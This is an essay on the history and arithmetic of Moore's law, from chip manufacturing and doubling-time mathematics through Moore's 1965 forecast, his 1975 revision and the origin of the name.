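# Moore's law and the belief in exponential progress in computing

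## Chips, doubling times and four quantities called Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, who ran research at the American chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore forecast that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Others later extended it to longer periods, to computers in general, and eventually to the date at which machines would match human intelligence, though no physical principle requires any of these doublings.

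### Transistors, wafers and yield

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. Intel's introductory *The Transistor, Explained* (2024) describes the standard type. Current enters at a source, passes through a channel with a gate on top, and leaves at a drain. A voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel, which lets current flow. Without the voltage, the current stops. On and off stand for one and zero. A few transistors form a logic gate, a circuit that computes AND, OR or NOT. Fewer than 30 can form a circuit that adds, and a processor contains millions or billions.

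An integrated circuit, or chip, is an electronic circuit whose components, including transistors, resistors, capacitors and diodes, are made together on one piece of silicon. Before chips, workers wired such parts together by hand on a board, as the engineer Chris Mack recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Fairchild's first silicon chip, announced in 1961, had four transistors. NVIDIA says that Rubin, its AI processor, has 336 billion.

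Chipmakers print these circuits with light. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the process, which starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. The chipmaker lays a thin film on the wafer, covers it with a light-sensitive coating, and projects ultraviolet light onto the coating through a patterned mask. Lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern on the way. This step, called lithography, determines how small the transistors can be. The chipmaker then washes away the parts of the coating that the light has weakened, etches the pattern, and fires ions into chosen patches of silicon to change how well they conduct.

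The lithography machine prints one copy of the pattern, shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next, according to *Lithography principles* by ASML, a Dutch company that makes these machines. The process is repeated for each layer, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Going from design to mass production can take up to four months, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. Finally, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into separate chips, from a few dozen to several thousand depending on their size.

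Printing explains most of the economics. One exposure prints every transistor in the pattern at once, so the cost depends mainly on how much silicon the factory processes and much less on how many transistors that silicon holds. Cost also depends on yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, and larger chips are more likely to be hit, so factories keep their air about 10,000 times cleaner than the air outside. Mack puts yields at around 20 percent in the 1970s and 80 to 90 percent by 2015. That improvement gives at least four times as many working chips per wafer with no change to the transistors.

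### Doubling times, logarithmic scales and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double. If it starts at N₀ and has a doubling time of T years, then after t years it has reached

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

If a chip's transistor count doubles every year, it doubles ten times in a decade and grows about 1,000-fold (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If it doubles every two years, it doubles only five times in a decade and grows 32-fold.

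Over decades, a small difference in the doubling time produces a large difference in the predicted number of transistors. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Ilkka Tuomi's critical history from 2002, starts with the 2,250 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and projects the count to 2000. Doubling every 18 months gives nearly 1.5 billion transistors, while doubling every two years gives about 52 million. Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million.

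An average doubling time calculated from two endpoints can also hide changes in pace between them. Going from Fairchild's four transistors to NVIDIA's 336 billion took a little over 36 doublings in some 65 years, an average of one every 21 or 22 months. Tuomi fitted trends to Intel's microprocessors family by family and found doubling times of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 processor of the 1980s, and 54 months across the early Pentium generations.

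People usually draw such growth on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal additions. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula shows what happens to exponential growth:

log N(t) = log N₀ + t × (log 2 / T).

Everything on the right is constant except t, so the graph is a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes it steeper. This is the basis for the rule of thumb in Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) that a straight line on a logarithmic axis means a constant growth rate. The scale also makes large errors look small. On a chart that spans nine powers of ten, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two misses by about a thirtieth of the chart's height, which most readers would call a good fit.

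A line that has been straight so far could also be the early part of an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a limit. The table compares two exponentials with a logistic function, the simplest kind of S-curve, that begins by doubling about every two years and has a ceiling of 1,000. All three start at 1.

| Year | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
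|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 31 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1,024 | 506 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 32,768 | 970 |

After ten years the S-curve is only 3 percent below the two-year exponential. That gap is smaller than the ordinary scatter in real data, so nobody with only the first decade of data could tell which curve they were on. The S-curve is at half the exponential's value after 20 years and about a thirty-fourth of it after 30. Raising the ceiling tenfold adds 3.3 doublings, which postpones the levelling off by less than seven years.

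### What exactly doubles

In *Lithography and the future of Moore's law*, Moore (1995) remarked that the term had come to cover "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that looks like a straight line on logarithmic paper. Most uses refer to one of four quantities: transistors per chip (the subject of the 1975 version), transistors per unit of chip area (density), cost per transistor, and computing performance per dollar. These improved together for long periods, which made them easy to treat as one thing, but simple arithmetic shows how they can diverge.

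Count and density differ by the size of the chip:

transistors per chip = transistor density × chip area.

A company can put more transistors on a chip without shrinking them if it uses more silicon. NVIDIA's Rubin consists of two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a lithography machine can expose at once, joined in a single package. Counting the package as one chip doubles the transistor count but leaves the density unchanged. Density can also rise while counts lag. Mack notes in IEEE Spectrum that by 2015 factories could economically put more than 10 billion transistors on a logic chip, yet few chips came near that number, largely because designs had not kept up. Most chips did not need the maximum anyway, and for those going into cars, appliances and toys, the benefit of smaller transistors was a lower price. Writers still confuse the two quantities. Our World in Data, for example,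 introduces a chart of transistors per chip as a chart of transistor density.

For cost, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, uses an identity:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor.

Good silicon means silicon in chips that work, so the amount depends on yield. Suppose a new generation of equipment prints every feature 30 percent smaller. Each transistor then takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its old area, and density doubles. If processing a square centimetre costs the same as before, the cost per transistor halves. Flamm finds that the processing cost per square centimetre stayed roughly constant for decades, because moves to larger wafers periodically offset increases in it. The cost per transistor falls by 21 percent a year if a new generation arrives every three years, and by almost 30 percent a year if one arrives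 every two.

The condition can fail, though. By Mack's figures for the decade before 2015, the area per transistor shrank by about 25 percent a year while the cost per unit area of finished silicon rose by about 10 percent a year. The cost per transistor therefore fell by about 17.5 percent a year (0.75 × 1.10 = 0.825). At those rates, density doubles every 2.4 years, but cost takes 3.6 years to halve. If the cost per unit area had risen by a third each year, transistors would have stopped getting cheaper, even with the same growth in density.

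Performance per dollar, or price-performance, is the furthest from anything Moore counted. Scientific American's *The Billion-Dollar Race to Reinvent the Computer Chip* points out that his 1965 paper did not explain how packing in more transistors would make a computer faster. Adding transistors does not always increase computing performance proportionally. In 1998 Intel released a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors and, a couple of months later, a second version with 19 million, which used the additional transistors for memory.

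Performance also has no natural unit. Tuomi notes that Intel's 8088 needed an average of 12 clock ticks per instruction, while processors around 2002 could carry out three or more instructions per tick. Clock speed alone would badly understate that progress. Standard test programs are a better measure, but manufacturers learned to tune their software to them, so the testers had to keep changing the tests.

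Moore's law is also applied to price-performance. In a popular version, the price of computing power halves every 18 months, which requires a fall of 37 percent a year. Tuomi collected the price studies available by about 1990, which adjusted for improvements in the machines. Most of them found annual falls of 20 to 30 percent, enough to halve the price in roughly two to three years. Prices fell quickly, but not fast enough to support the 18-month claim. A computer's price also includes disk drives, displays and whatever profit margin competition allows, and these need not change at the same rate as transistors.

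Whether Moore's law still holds therefore depends on which quantity the speaker means. Jonathan Koomey (2026) concludes in *What's next for computing?* that it is slowing, based on data through 2025 on transistors per chip in CPUs, the general-purpose processors in computers. Cost per transistor and performance per dollar must be measured separately.

### From an observed trend to machine intelligence

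People who cite Moore's law in an argument about the future often make several claims at once. The most modest is that some stated quantity doubled every so many months between two dates. Data can settle this, but chips stay on the market for about a decade, so analysts have to choose which year to assign to each one. That freedom makes it easier to fit a straight line. Tuomi's example is a 16-kilobit memory chip that was available in 1976, though shipments might justify placing it in 1983.

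A forecaster who claims that the trend will continue for a stated time needs to explain what sustains it, and specialists disagree about that. Mollick (2006) describes the common explanation that the law is a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which companies turn its predictions into production goals and make it look valid by meeting them. Mack largely shares this view and adds that firms feared falling behind their competitors. Tuomi rejects it and argues that the industry grew under unusual economic conditions, in which the supply of technology set the pace and demand mattered little. The dispute matters for forecasts because if companies sustain a trend by spending, it lasts only while they can afford the next step and expect customers for it, and past transistor counts don't show how long that will be.

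A broader claim is that computing in general improves exponentially. Tuomi traces how writers arrived at it, moving from the number of components on a chip to the chip's processing power, then to the power of whole computers, then to the price of that power. Processing power also depends on speed, the power of whole computers on software and slower parts, and prices on markets. Tuomi grants that any of these versions might be true, but each needs its own data because a transistor count is not evidence for it.

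The most ambitious claim is that machine intelligence will follow. Supporting it requires a forecast of computation per dollar, an estimate of how much computation intelligence requires, and a reason to think that the missing ingredient is computation rather than knowledge of what to compute. Someone could therefore accept every data point since 1965 and still reject the conclusion, while others could expect very capable machines soon for reasons that have little to do with transistors.

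Ten cases, from Moore's article to the trend lines that researchers now draw for AI systems, combine these claims in different ways. The same questions apply to each. What did people measure, and was it what they went on to discuss? How many years of data did they have, and how many years ahead did they extrapolate? What kept the trend going, and could it last as long as the forecast needed? What did they, or their readers, infer from the trend?

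## Moore's 1965 article on the cheapest number of components per chip

*Electronics*, an American trade weekly, asked Moore to predict what would happen to the semiconductor components industry over the next ten years. His four-page answer appeared in the issue of 19 April 1965. The doubling forecast takes up one paragraph. In most of the rest, Moore argues that chips would become the cheapest way to build electronics, and that the cheapest chips would hold more and more components.

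### Reluctant customers

Many of the engineers who might have bought chips in 1965 did not want them. Moore recalled in 1995 that they preferred to design their own circuits and thought semiconductor companies should just supply the transistors and diodes. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) described other complaints. Engineers could measure a separate transistor before wiring it into a circuit, but they could test a chip only as a whole. A chip also cost more and performed worse than the same circuit built from separate parts.

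Early chips were expensive. The MIT laboratory that designed the Apollo guidance computer ordered its first 100 Fairchild chips in 1962 at $43.50 each, according to EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*. Each chip held seven components, so each component cost more than six dollars. In *Role of Fairchild in Silicon Technology* (1998), Moore conceded that these chips performed no better than conventional circuits. They took up less room, and the first buyers were mostly military contractors. "But I could see that things were beginning to change," he says in the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015).

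Moore had drafted the article as a 19-page Fairchild company paper, *The future of integrated electronics* (1965). According to Laws (2015), in *Moore's Law@50*, it was meant to get Fairchild's customers to use the most advanced technology in their new computers. The forecast was therefore sales material as well as analysis, which may explain why the article is more optimistic than Moore's later memories. In 1965 he wrote that most commercial computer makers had machines with chips in design or early production, and that these machines cost less and performed better than conventional ones. In 2006 he remembered the chips of that time as too expensive for commercial systems.

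Prices were changing fast enough that both accounts may be partly right. The historian David Brock writes in the Computer History Museum's *Core 2015* that by 1963 Fairchild could make its simple digital chips for less than the separate parts of an equivalent circuit. Walter Isaacson recounts in the same volume that in 1964 Robert Noyce, Fairchild's general manager, decided to sell the simplest chips for less than they cost to make. Noyce expected equipment makers to design the chips into new products, and the resulting orders to bring costs down.

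The economic argument was older than the article. Moore had contributed a chapter to *Microelectronics*, a 1963 book edited by Edward Keonjian. The Electrochemical Society's history page, *Moore's Law*, quotes his biographers as saying that he published his ideas before he began giving talks about them. He gave one such talk to a local section of the society on 2 December 1964, promising to extrapolate chip technology into the future. Brock describes the 1965 article as Moore's usual view, concerned with economics as much as with technology, plus a numerical prediction. On that reading, the article added a rate and a date to an argument Moore had been making since about 1963.

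### The U-shaped cost curve

Moore starts from the cost of a single component on a chip. In a simple circuit, an extra component costs almost nothing because the piece of silicon and its package stay the same, so doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each. But every extra component can also fail and ruin the chip. Beyond a certain number, the cost of the chips thrown away outweighs the saving, and the cost per component rises. A graph of cost per component against the number of components is therefore U-shaped, and its lowest point shows the cheapest number to put on one chip.

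The cheapest number of components per chip was about ten in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, provided that companies could make such circuits in moderate quantities. He also expected each component to cost a tenth as much as in 1965, which means the cost would halve about every 18 months. A chip with the cheapest number of components would cost about twice as much in 1970 as in 1965, because it would have 20 times as many components at a tenth of the cost each.

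Moore's figure is the number of components per chip at which each component costs the least, and engineers could always build a chip with more. Semiconductor Digest stresses this because later versions of the law left out cost and counted only transistors.

A simple model, which is not in Moore's article, shows where the bottom of the U comes from. Suppose that processing and packaging one chip costs C, however many components n it holds, and that its yield is

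Y = exp(−n/k).

The constant k describes how good the factory is: a chip with k components has a 37 percent chance of working (1/e). To get one working chip, the factory must make 1/Y chips on average, so each working component costs

c(n) = C / (n × Y) = (C/n) × exp(n/k).

As n grows, C/n falls and exp(n/k) rises. The natural logarithm of the cost per component is log C − log n + n/k. Its slope, −1/n + 1/k, is zero when n = k, so the cost per component is lowest on a chip with k components, where it equals eC/k, or about 2.7 × C/k. If k doubles, the number of components that minimizes this cost also doubles, and the minimum cost per component halves.

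With k = 50, as in 1965, a chip with 50 components has the lowest cost per component. The cost per component is 2.2 times as high for a chip with 10 components, 36 percent higher for one with 100, and five times as high for one with 200.

The yield formula is a version of the simplest one that engineers use. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* gives it as Y = exp(−D₀A), where D₀ is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. If each component has area a, then A = n × a and k = 1/(D₀ × a). The best number of components per chip therefore rises when the factory gets cleaner or when components shrink. Fairchild's first planar transistors, the flat type on which its chips were based, had very low yields until the company removed dust and other particles from the process.

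The formula assumes that defects fall evenly and independently across the wafer. In practice they cluster, so more chips have no defects than the formula predicts, and the best size is larger than k.

Murphy (1964), at Bell Telephone Laboratories, also found a cheapest chip size, in a paper published four months before Moore's article. *Cost-size optima of monolithic integrated circuits* derived a cost curve for a chip with N identical components and allowed for defect rates that vary from chip to chip. Moore's article treated yield far more loosely, but it gave the cheapest number of components for specific years.

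### From five chips to 65,000

Moore wrote that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had grown "at a rate of roughly a factor of two per year". He expected this to continue in the short term. He called the longer term "a bit more uncertain", but saw no reason why the rate should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 in 1975.

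The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. Moore's graph starts with one component in 1959 and doubles every year:

N(year) = 2^(year − 1959).

For 1975, that gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536. The article does not name the devices behind the line's five data points. Laws (2019) worked out the probable devices in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*. In 1967 Moore had asked a colleague, Harry Sello, to prepare slides of Fairchild's chips by year, and Sello's widow later found the handwritten note Moore had sent with the request. The table combines Laws's identifications with the component counts in EEJournal.

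| Year | Fairchild device that Moore probably plotted | Components | Doubling line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single planar transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half of a shift-register stage | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop (stores one bit) | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 64 |

Every device is within 13 percent of the line. The 1963 match is weaker evidence, though, because the chip in Sello's photograph has 33 components. Laws suggests the 18-component device instead because 18 is the value on Moore's graph.

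The first device is a planar transistor, not an integrated circuit. Moore included it because chip technology began with it. That was reasonable, since the pace hardly depends on this point. The number of components rose from seven in 1962 to 58 in 1965, which is three doublings in three years. Without the transistor, however, Moore had only three years of data on actual chips, from which he projected ten years ahead.

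In 2006, Moore described the last device as a chip in Fairchild's laboratory that the company had been about to introduce, so its cost in regular production was still an estimate in 1965.

The link between the cost curves and the graph is loose. The curves concern the cheapest number of components per chip, but the points on the graph are counts from real devices. Moore explained the connection in 1995 by saying that costs rise so steeply beyond the minimum that the most complex chip of any year could not be far past it. But in the model above, a chip with twice the cheapest number of components costs 36 percent more per component, which a customer short of space might gladly pay.

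The line and the cost curves also give different figures for 1970. Eleven doublings from 1959 give 2,048 components, about twice the 1,000 that Moore took from the curves. Growth from 50 components in 1965 to 1,000 in 1970 means doubling about every 14 months, and at that pace the number would reach 20,000 in 1975, less than a third of the published forecast. The article does not mention the discrepancy. Moore was probably reading both figures off logarithmic graphs, on which a factor of two is a small distance. He later admitted that he had not expected much precision and was trying to show that the technology had a future.

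### Building such a chip, and paying for it

Moore argued that 65,000 components could fit on a chip without making transistors any smaller. Manufacturers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, which allows 500 to the inch and 250,000 to the square inch. At that density, 65,000 components need about a quarter of a square inch, or a third of a wafer one inch across. Moore assumed that wiring would take up no extra space, which he considered realistic because engineers were already experimenting with layers of metal separated by insulating films.

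With components packed more tightly but no smaller, much of the improvement would have to come from yield. Moore, a chemist by training, was confident that it could. Thermodynamics often limits the yield of a chemical reaction, but he knew of nothing comparable that would stop a factory from making every chip work. Companies had little reason to try in 1965, because the package cost far more than the silicon inside it. He expected yields to rise as high as was "economically justified", through engineering effort but no new fundamental research. In the article's account, the trend would therefore depend on somebody finding that effort worthwhile.

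Moore also considered whether tens of thousands of components on one chip would overheat. A fast computer of the day would glow brightly, he wrote, if it were squeezed into the volume of its components alone. He expected chips to avoid this because they are flat, so every source of heat is close to a surface that can be cooled. Most of the power goes into charging the wires and other parts that hold charge, and a small circuit has less to charge. Shrinking a chip's dimensions would even let it run faster for the same power per unit area.

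Under the heading "Day of reckoning", Moore considered whether such chips would be worth building. A complex chip takes a lot of design work, and a company that sells only a few copies has to recover the whole design cost from them. He suggested spreading the cost over many identical chips, or finding flexible design methods, perhaps with programs that would turn a logic diagram into a finished layout. He also said it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller chips, packaged separately and wired together. This qualifies his argument, because the cost curve covers only manufacturing, and the chip that is cheapest to make may not be part of the cheapest system.

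Moore also expected integration to change digital electronics far more than linear circuits, such as radio amplifiers. Linear circuits often need large capacitors and coils, which store energy in a volume, and a flat chip has little volume.

Moore predicts home computers, or at least terminals connected to a central computer, along with automatic controls for cars and portable personal communications equipment. He also expects computers to become more powerful, but he gives no rate, and his remark about speed and power per unit area is the closest he comes to forecasting performance. His projections end in 1975, and he does not call the doubling a law.

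### Objections

Critics of integrated circuits in the mid-1960s mostly objected to the yield, the share of devices that work. Factories were then making single transistors with yields of 10 to 20 percent, as Moore recounted in 2006. A circuit with eight transistors works only if all eight do, so the critics multiplied 0.2 by itself eight times and got a yield of about one in 390,000. Potential customers concluded that they might never receive the chips they ordered.

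The critics' calculation is correct if transistors on a chip fail independently and as often as transistors made separately. In the model, a 20 percent yield for a single component corresponds to a k of about 0.6, so putting even two components together would raise the cost of each. The critics could therefore have accepted Moore's reasoning about the curve and still rejected his conclusion, because they disagreed about k. The evidence was already against their value. Fairchild was selling a chip with 34 components by about 1964, which would hardly have been possible at the yield the critics assumed, and Moore reported that ordinary chips now had yields comparable to those of individual devices.

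The small amount of data is harder to defend. Five points are not much support for a thousandfold extrapolation, and all five came from Moore's own company. Other firms had built bigger chips. Live Science's *Computer scientist lays out 'Moore's law'* mentions one with 16 transistors at RCA in 1961 and one with 120 at General Microelectronics by 1964, both about four times the number on Moore's line. He could have replied that he was looking for the cheapest number of components and that a large chip is not necessarily a cheap one. But that reply fits poorly with his own shortcut of treating the most complex chips as close to the cheapest.

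The omission makes little difference to the rate. Going from 16 transistors to 120 in three years takes 2.9 doublings, or about one a year. A line through those two chips would have had nearly the same slope as Moore's and reached 65,000 components about two years earlier. Two chips are very little evidence, but they don't suggest that Fairchild's own products had misled Moore about the rate.

Other forecasts from the time differed widely, even among well-informed people. At a 1964 conference in New York, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year about a decade later. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola predicted that a finished wafer would cost $10. Moore later calculated that, taken together, these predictions meant the whole industry would need only 3,000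 wafers a year, at a total manufacturing cost of $30,000, so they could not all be right. At the time he had thought Haggerty perceptive and Knowles ridiculous, but Haggerty's figure proved far too low, and the industry achieved what Knowles had predicted.

Moore's forecast held up well through 1975, which is partly why people remember it and not other forecasts. Brock finds little evidence that the article attracted much attention in 1965, although a few influential readers, including the Caltech engineer Carver Mead, began to spread its message.

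## The 1975 revision and how the forecast came to be called a law

At an engineering conference in 1975, Moore, by then at Intel, reviewed his forecast. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) reported that the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year since the first chips appeared. Moore split the growth into three causes, considered how long each could last, and concluded that the doubling time would soon lengthen to two years.

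### Nine doublings instead of ten

The 1965 article had forecast 65,000 components for 1975. The most complex chip on the new graph was an Intel memory chip with 16,384 bits. Moore explained in 1995 that he counted about two components per bit, which gives roughly 32,000, or half the forecast. Growth from about 60 components in 1965 to 32,000 is about 500-fold, or nine doublings. Moore said in the Los Angeles Times that there had been nine doublings instead of ten, but that this "still followed pretty well along the curve". The forecast ran about a year ahead of events, which is very good for an extrapolation from five data points.

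Intel's *Moore's Law graph* gives a more flattering result, listing a 1975 memory chip with 65,536 transistors and putting Moore's forecast within one percent. That conflicts with Moore's own count. The graph's figure is exactly what his 1965 line gives for 1975 (2¹⁶), so someone may have copied the forecast and presented it as the outcome.

Tuomi judges the forecast more strictly and calls it wrong. In 1965 Moore had predicted the number of components per chip at which each component would be cheapest, but in 1975 he plotted the most complex chips that companies could sell, without pointing out the change. Intel stopped making the 16,384-bit chip within months, so it was probably never the cheapest way to buy components. The evidence supports the forecast as a statement about the most complex chips, but it provides little evidence about Moore's original claim about cost.

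### Larger chips, finer lines and cleverness

To explain the growth, Moore first measured how much larger chips had become. The area of the most complex devices grew about 20-fold between the first planar transistor in 1959 and the memory chip of 1975.

The second cause was finer lines, which narrowed from about 25 micrometres on the first chips, in 1961, to 5 micrometres on the 1975 chip. The area a component needs shrinks with the square of the line width, so this change alone allows (25/5)² = 25 times as many components in the same space. Moore fitted a trend to the average of line widths and spacings, extended it over the period from 1959 to 1975, and got a factor of about 32.

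Together these two causes explain a 640-fold increase (20 × 32). But 16 annual doublings make an increase of about 65,000-fold, roughly 100 times as much. Moore attributed the missing factor to "circuit and device cleverness". On early chips, wiring and the gaps that insulate components had taken up much of the area. Engineers had since found ways to shrink both, and had made the components nearly as small as the line width allowed.

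| Cause of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Doubling time from this cause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 3.7 years |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | 3.2 years |
| Cleverness | about 100 | 6.7 | 2.4 years |
| All three | about 65,000 | 16 | 1 year |

Cleverness had contributed the most of any cause, but it was the one about to run out. The 1975 chip was a charge-coupled device, or CCD, which stores bits as packets of charge in the silicon and moves them along a row of closely spaced electrodes. The components inside the array need no contacts of their own, so the array wastes almost no area. Moore thought better packing could add at most another factor of four, and only in circuits that pass their data along in sequence, as this one does.

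Moore expected the other two causes of growth to continue. Larger chips required fewer defects per unit of area, and he saw no fundamental obstacle to that as long as the savings justified the effort. Single transistors with features smaller than a micrometre already worked, so lines could still shrink at least fivefold. With these two causes alone, the number of components would double 9.3 times in 16 years, or about once every 21 months. He wrote that the new rate "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade.

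Tuomi objects that Moore's arithmetic assumes a chip with about 64,000 components, while the chip on his graph had 32,000. Correcting this reduces the factor for cleverness from about 100 to about 50, which is still the largest of the three. The forecast doesn't depend on that factor, because Moore measured chip area and line width directly, and the slower rate follows from those two.

The Computer History Museum's *1965*, an entry in its online history of the chip, says Moore also revised the forecast because he had added more microprocessors to his data, which were less dense than memory chips. His paper does not mention this and attributes the slowdown entirely to the limit to cleverness. He gave the same explanation to an audience at the museum in 2005, saying "There was no waste space left" (transcript by Microprocessor Report, 2005).

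### The memory chip that failed

Moore expected growth to stay close to annual doubling at first, then slow over about five years. He later blamed the delay in his predicted slowdown on "too much information". He knew that Intel was about to announce a CCD memory with four times the capacity and was working on another with 16 times. Both would have kept the industry close to annual doubling.

Neither became a commercial product. Engineers had found that memory chips occasionally lost bits at random, and they traced the fault to small amounts of radioactive material in the packaging, which emitted alpha particles that knocked enough charge loose in the silicon to erase a bit. CCDs were especially vulnerable, for the same reason that they later worked well as image sensors in cameras. Intel gave up on selling its CCDs as memories and used them to study the problem, which also affected DRAM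 (dynamic random-access memory, which stores each bit with a transistor and a capacitor).

Growth therefore slowed immediately. Intel's first 64-kilobit DRAM went on sale in 1979, according to Tuomi. By Moore's way of counting, it had about 130,000 components, so the count had doubled twice in the four years since 1975. At the old rate of one doubling a year, it would have doubled four times.

Moore also predicted chips with "several million components" within ten years. His paper does not show the calculation, but his factors allow a reconstruction. If the same trends continued for ten more years, chip area would grow 6.5-fold and finer lines would multiply density by 8.7, together increasing the number of components about 57-fold. The last factor of four from cleverness would bring the increase to about 227-fold, turning 32,000 components into about 7 million.

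By 1985 Intel had developed a one-megabit DRAM with about 2.1 million components, a transistor and a capacitor for each bit. This was less than a third of the reconstructed forecast. Without the extra factor of four, the same calculation gives 1.9 million, which is close to the actual count. Moore said in 1995 that he should have drawn this line, which changed slope immediately and followed chip area and line width. Processors had far fewer components than memory chips. Intel's 80386, also from 1985, had 275,000 transistors.

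Moore predicted the growth rate more accurately than the number of components per chip. Memory chips went from 16 kilobits to one megabit in ten years, a 64-fold increase, or a doubling every 20 months. This is a little faster than the two years Moore announced and very close to the 21 months that his factors imply. Counting from the 32,000 components of 1975 to the million transistors of 1985, without the capacitors, gives exactly five doublings in ten years. The usual two-year figure is therefore so precise partly because people changed what they counted.

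A trend can become too expensive for a single company to follow, as happened with the megabit chip. Intel would have had to spend $400 million on factories to make it in volume, at a time when nobody was earning money on memory chips. Intel left the DRAM business instead, and other firms continued to increase memory capacity.

### One law or several

Mollick argues that Moore's law looks accurate because people kept replacing it. He counts at least three laws. The first, from 1965, concerned cost. The second, from 1975, concerned the technical limit, and Moore explained it by chip area, line width and design. The third developed from the late 1970s and covered memory chips and processors, eventually including processor speed. People gave each new version the reputation of the one before, although it measured something else or predicted a different rate.

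Mollick's best evidence is a gap in the 1975 graph. It has points from the early 1960s and many from the early 1970s, but none from 1965 to 1968. Moore said in 1979 that he had struggled to identify any product from those years that came close to the limit of what was possible. Mollick could not find exact counts for the best chips of the period, but he infers that they fell below the line. If so, the straight line hides a slowdown, followed by growth faster than a doubling a year until the chips caught up.

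The chips were missing because of the design costs that Moore had worried about in 1965. Factories could make larger chips than anyone had a use for. Complex chips tended to be so specialised that a computer needed only one of each, and the industry was building about 10,000 computers a year, as Moore recalled in Microprocessor Report. Sales on that scale could not pay for the design. Chip packages also had too few connections to link complex chips together. Tuomi quotes Moore's admission that the industry had "simply circumvented" these problems by turning to calculators and memory chips, which sold in large numbers.

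Moore left out weaker chips because he wanted to show the most that technology could achieve. As a result, his graph could not show how often the industry fell short of that limit. When he plotted Intel's products of 1977 and 1978 against the line, most had between a tenth and a thousandth of the maximum number of components.

Readers of the popular versions had little chance of noticing the restriction. Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, used the graph in *Large-scale integration* (1977), in the March issue of *Science* devoted to electronics, and in the opening article of *Microelectronics* (1977), a special issue of *Scientific American* that September. He added no chips from after 1975. Moore's caption had referred to "complex integrated circuits", but Noyce's mentioned only "circuit complexity", as if the line described chips in general. One industry analyst wrote in 1981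 that Noyce's graphs had been widely copied. Mollick believes these articles fixed the idea of an unbroken law in the public mind, though he concedes his evidence is circumstantial.

Mollick's other complaint is that people settled the rate only after seeing the data. He plotted 43 DRAM chips from five generations, sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, and found that the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months. The fitted curve explained 76 percent of the variation. Since Moore had said only that the new rate "might approximate" two years, doubling times of 20, 26 or 30 months could all pass as confirmation.

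The 26-month estimate is imprecise. If the 43 data points are independent, the usual formula for a straight-line fit to logarithms, with 76 percent of the variation explained, gives a range of about 22 to 32 months for the doubling time. Chips of the same generation resemble each other, so the points are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is larger. Mollick also measured transistor density, whereas Moore had forecast the number of components on a whole chip. Chips were also getting larger, so the number per chip must have doubled faster than every 26 months.

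Mollick argues persuasively that no single law covers the period from 1959 onwards. The annual doublings before 1975 support a different forecast, so they are not evidence for a two-year law. The gap and the relabelled graph also made the early record look smoother than it was.

But Moore's revision was still a forecast, because he published the new rate before growth slowed, gave a reason that others could check, and could have been wrong if designers had kept finding wasted space or if lines had stopped shrinking. Mollick replies that Moore had inside knowledge, by Moore's own estimate a year or two ahead of most people, so he may have seen the slowdown coming at Intel. That might explain how he foresaw the change, but it hardly explains how his rate stayed roughly accurate for 20 years. The inside knowledge made the forecast worse, because it concerned CCD memories that never reached the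 market.

### From Mead's conversations to print

The name probably came from Carver Mead, a Caltech engineer who had known Moore since about 1960 and consulted weekly for Fairchild. In Rachel Courtland's *Q&A*, Mead said that Moore gave him copies of the graph long before it was published. Moore also asked him how small a transistor could get before electrons leaked through its insulating layers, a quantum effect called tunnelling. Mead and a student, Bruce Hoeneisen, calculated that transistors would still work at about 150 nanometres, roughly a hundredth of the size that people had thought possible. Mead first presented this work in 1968. It gave engineers a physical reason, beyond the trend on Moore's graph, to think that transistors could keep shrinking for a long time.

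Nobody knows exactly when Mead began calling the forecast a law. Accounts quoted by Caltech date the name to around 1975 and describe Mead as unsure whether he or a man named Waller came up with it. Larry Waller was a journalist who later co-wrote a profile of Mead. This fits *Better, Cheaper Chips* in the Los Angeles Times, where Mead says he thinks he first used the phrase in a casual chat with a writer. The Associated Press dated the name to the early 1970s, but no printed use from those years has turned up. Dan Goncharoff noted in a 2015 message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list that a 1976 research report co-written by Mead mentions Moore several times without using the term.

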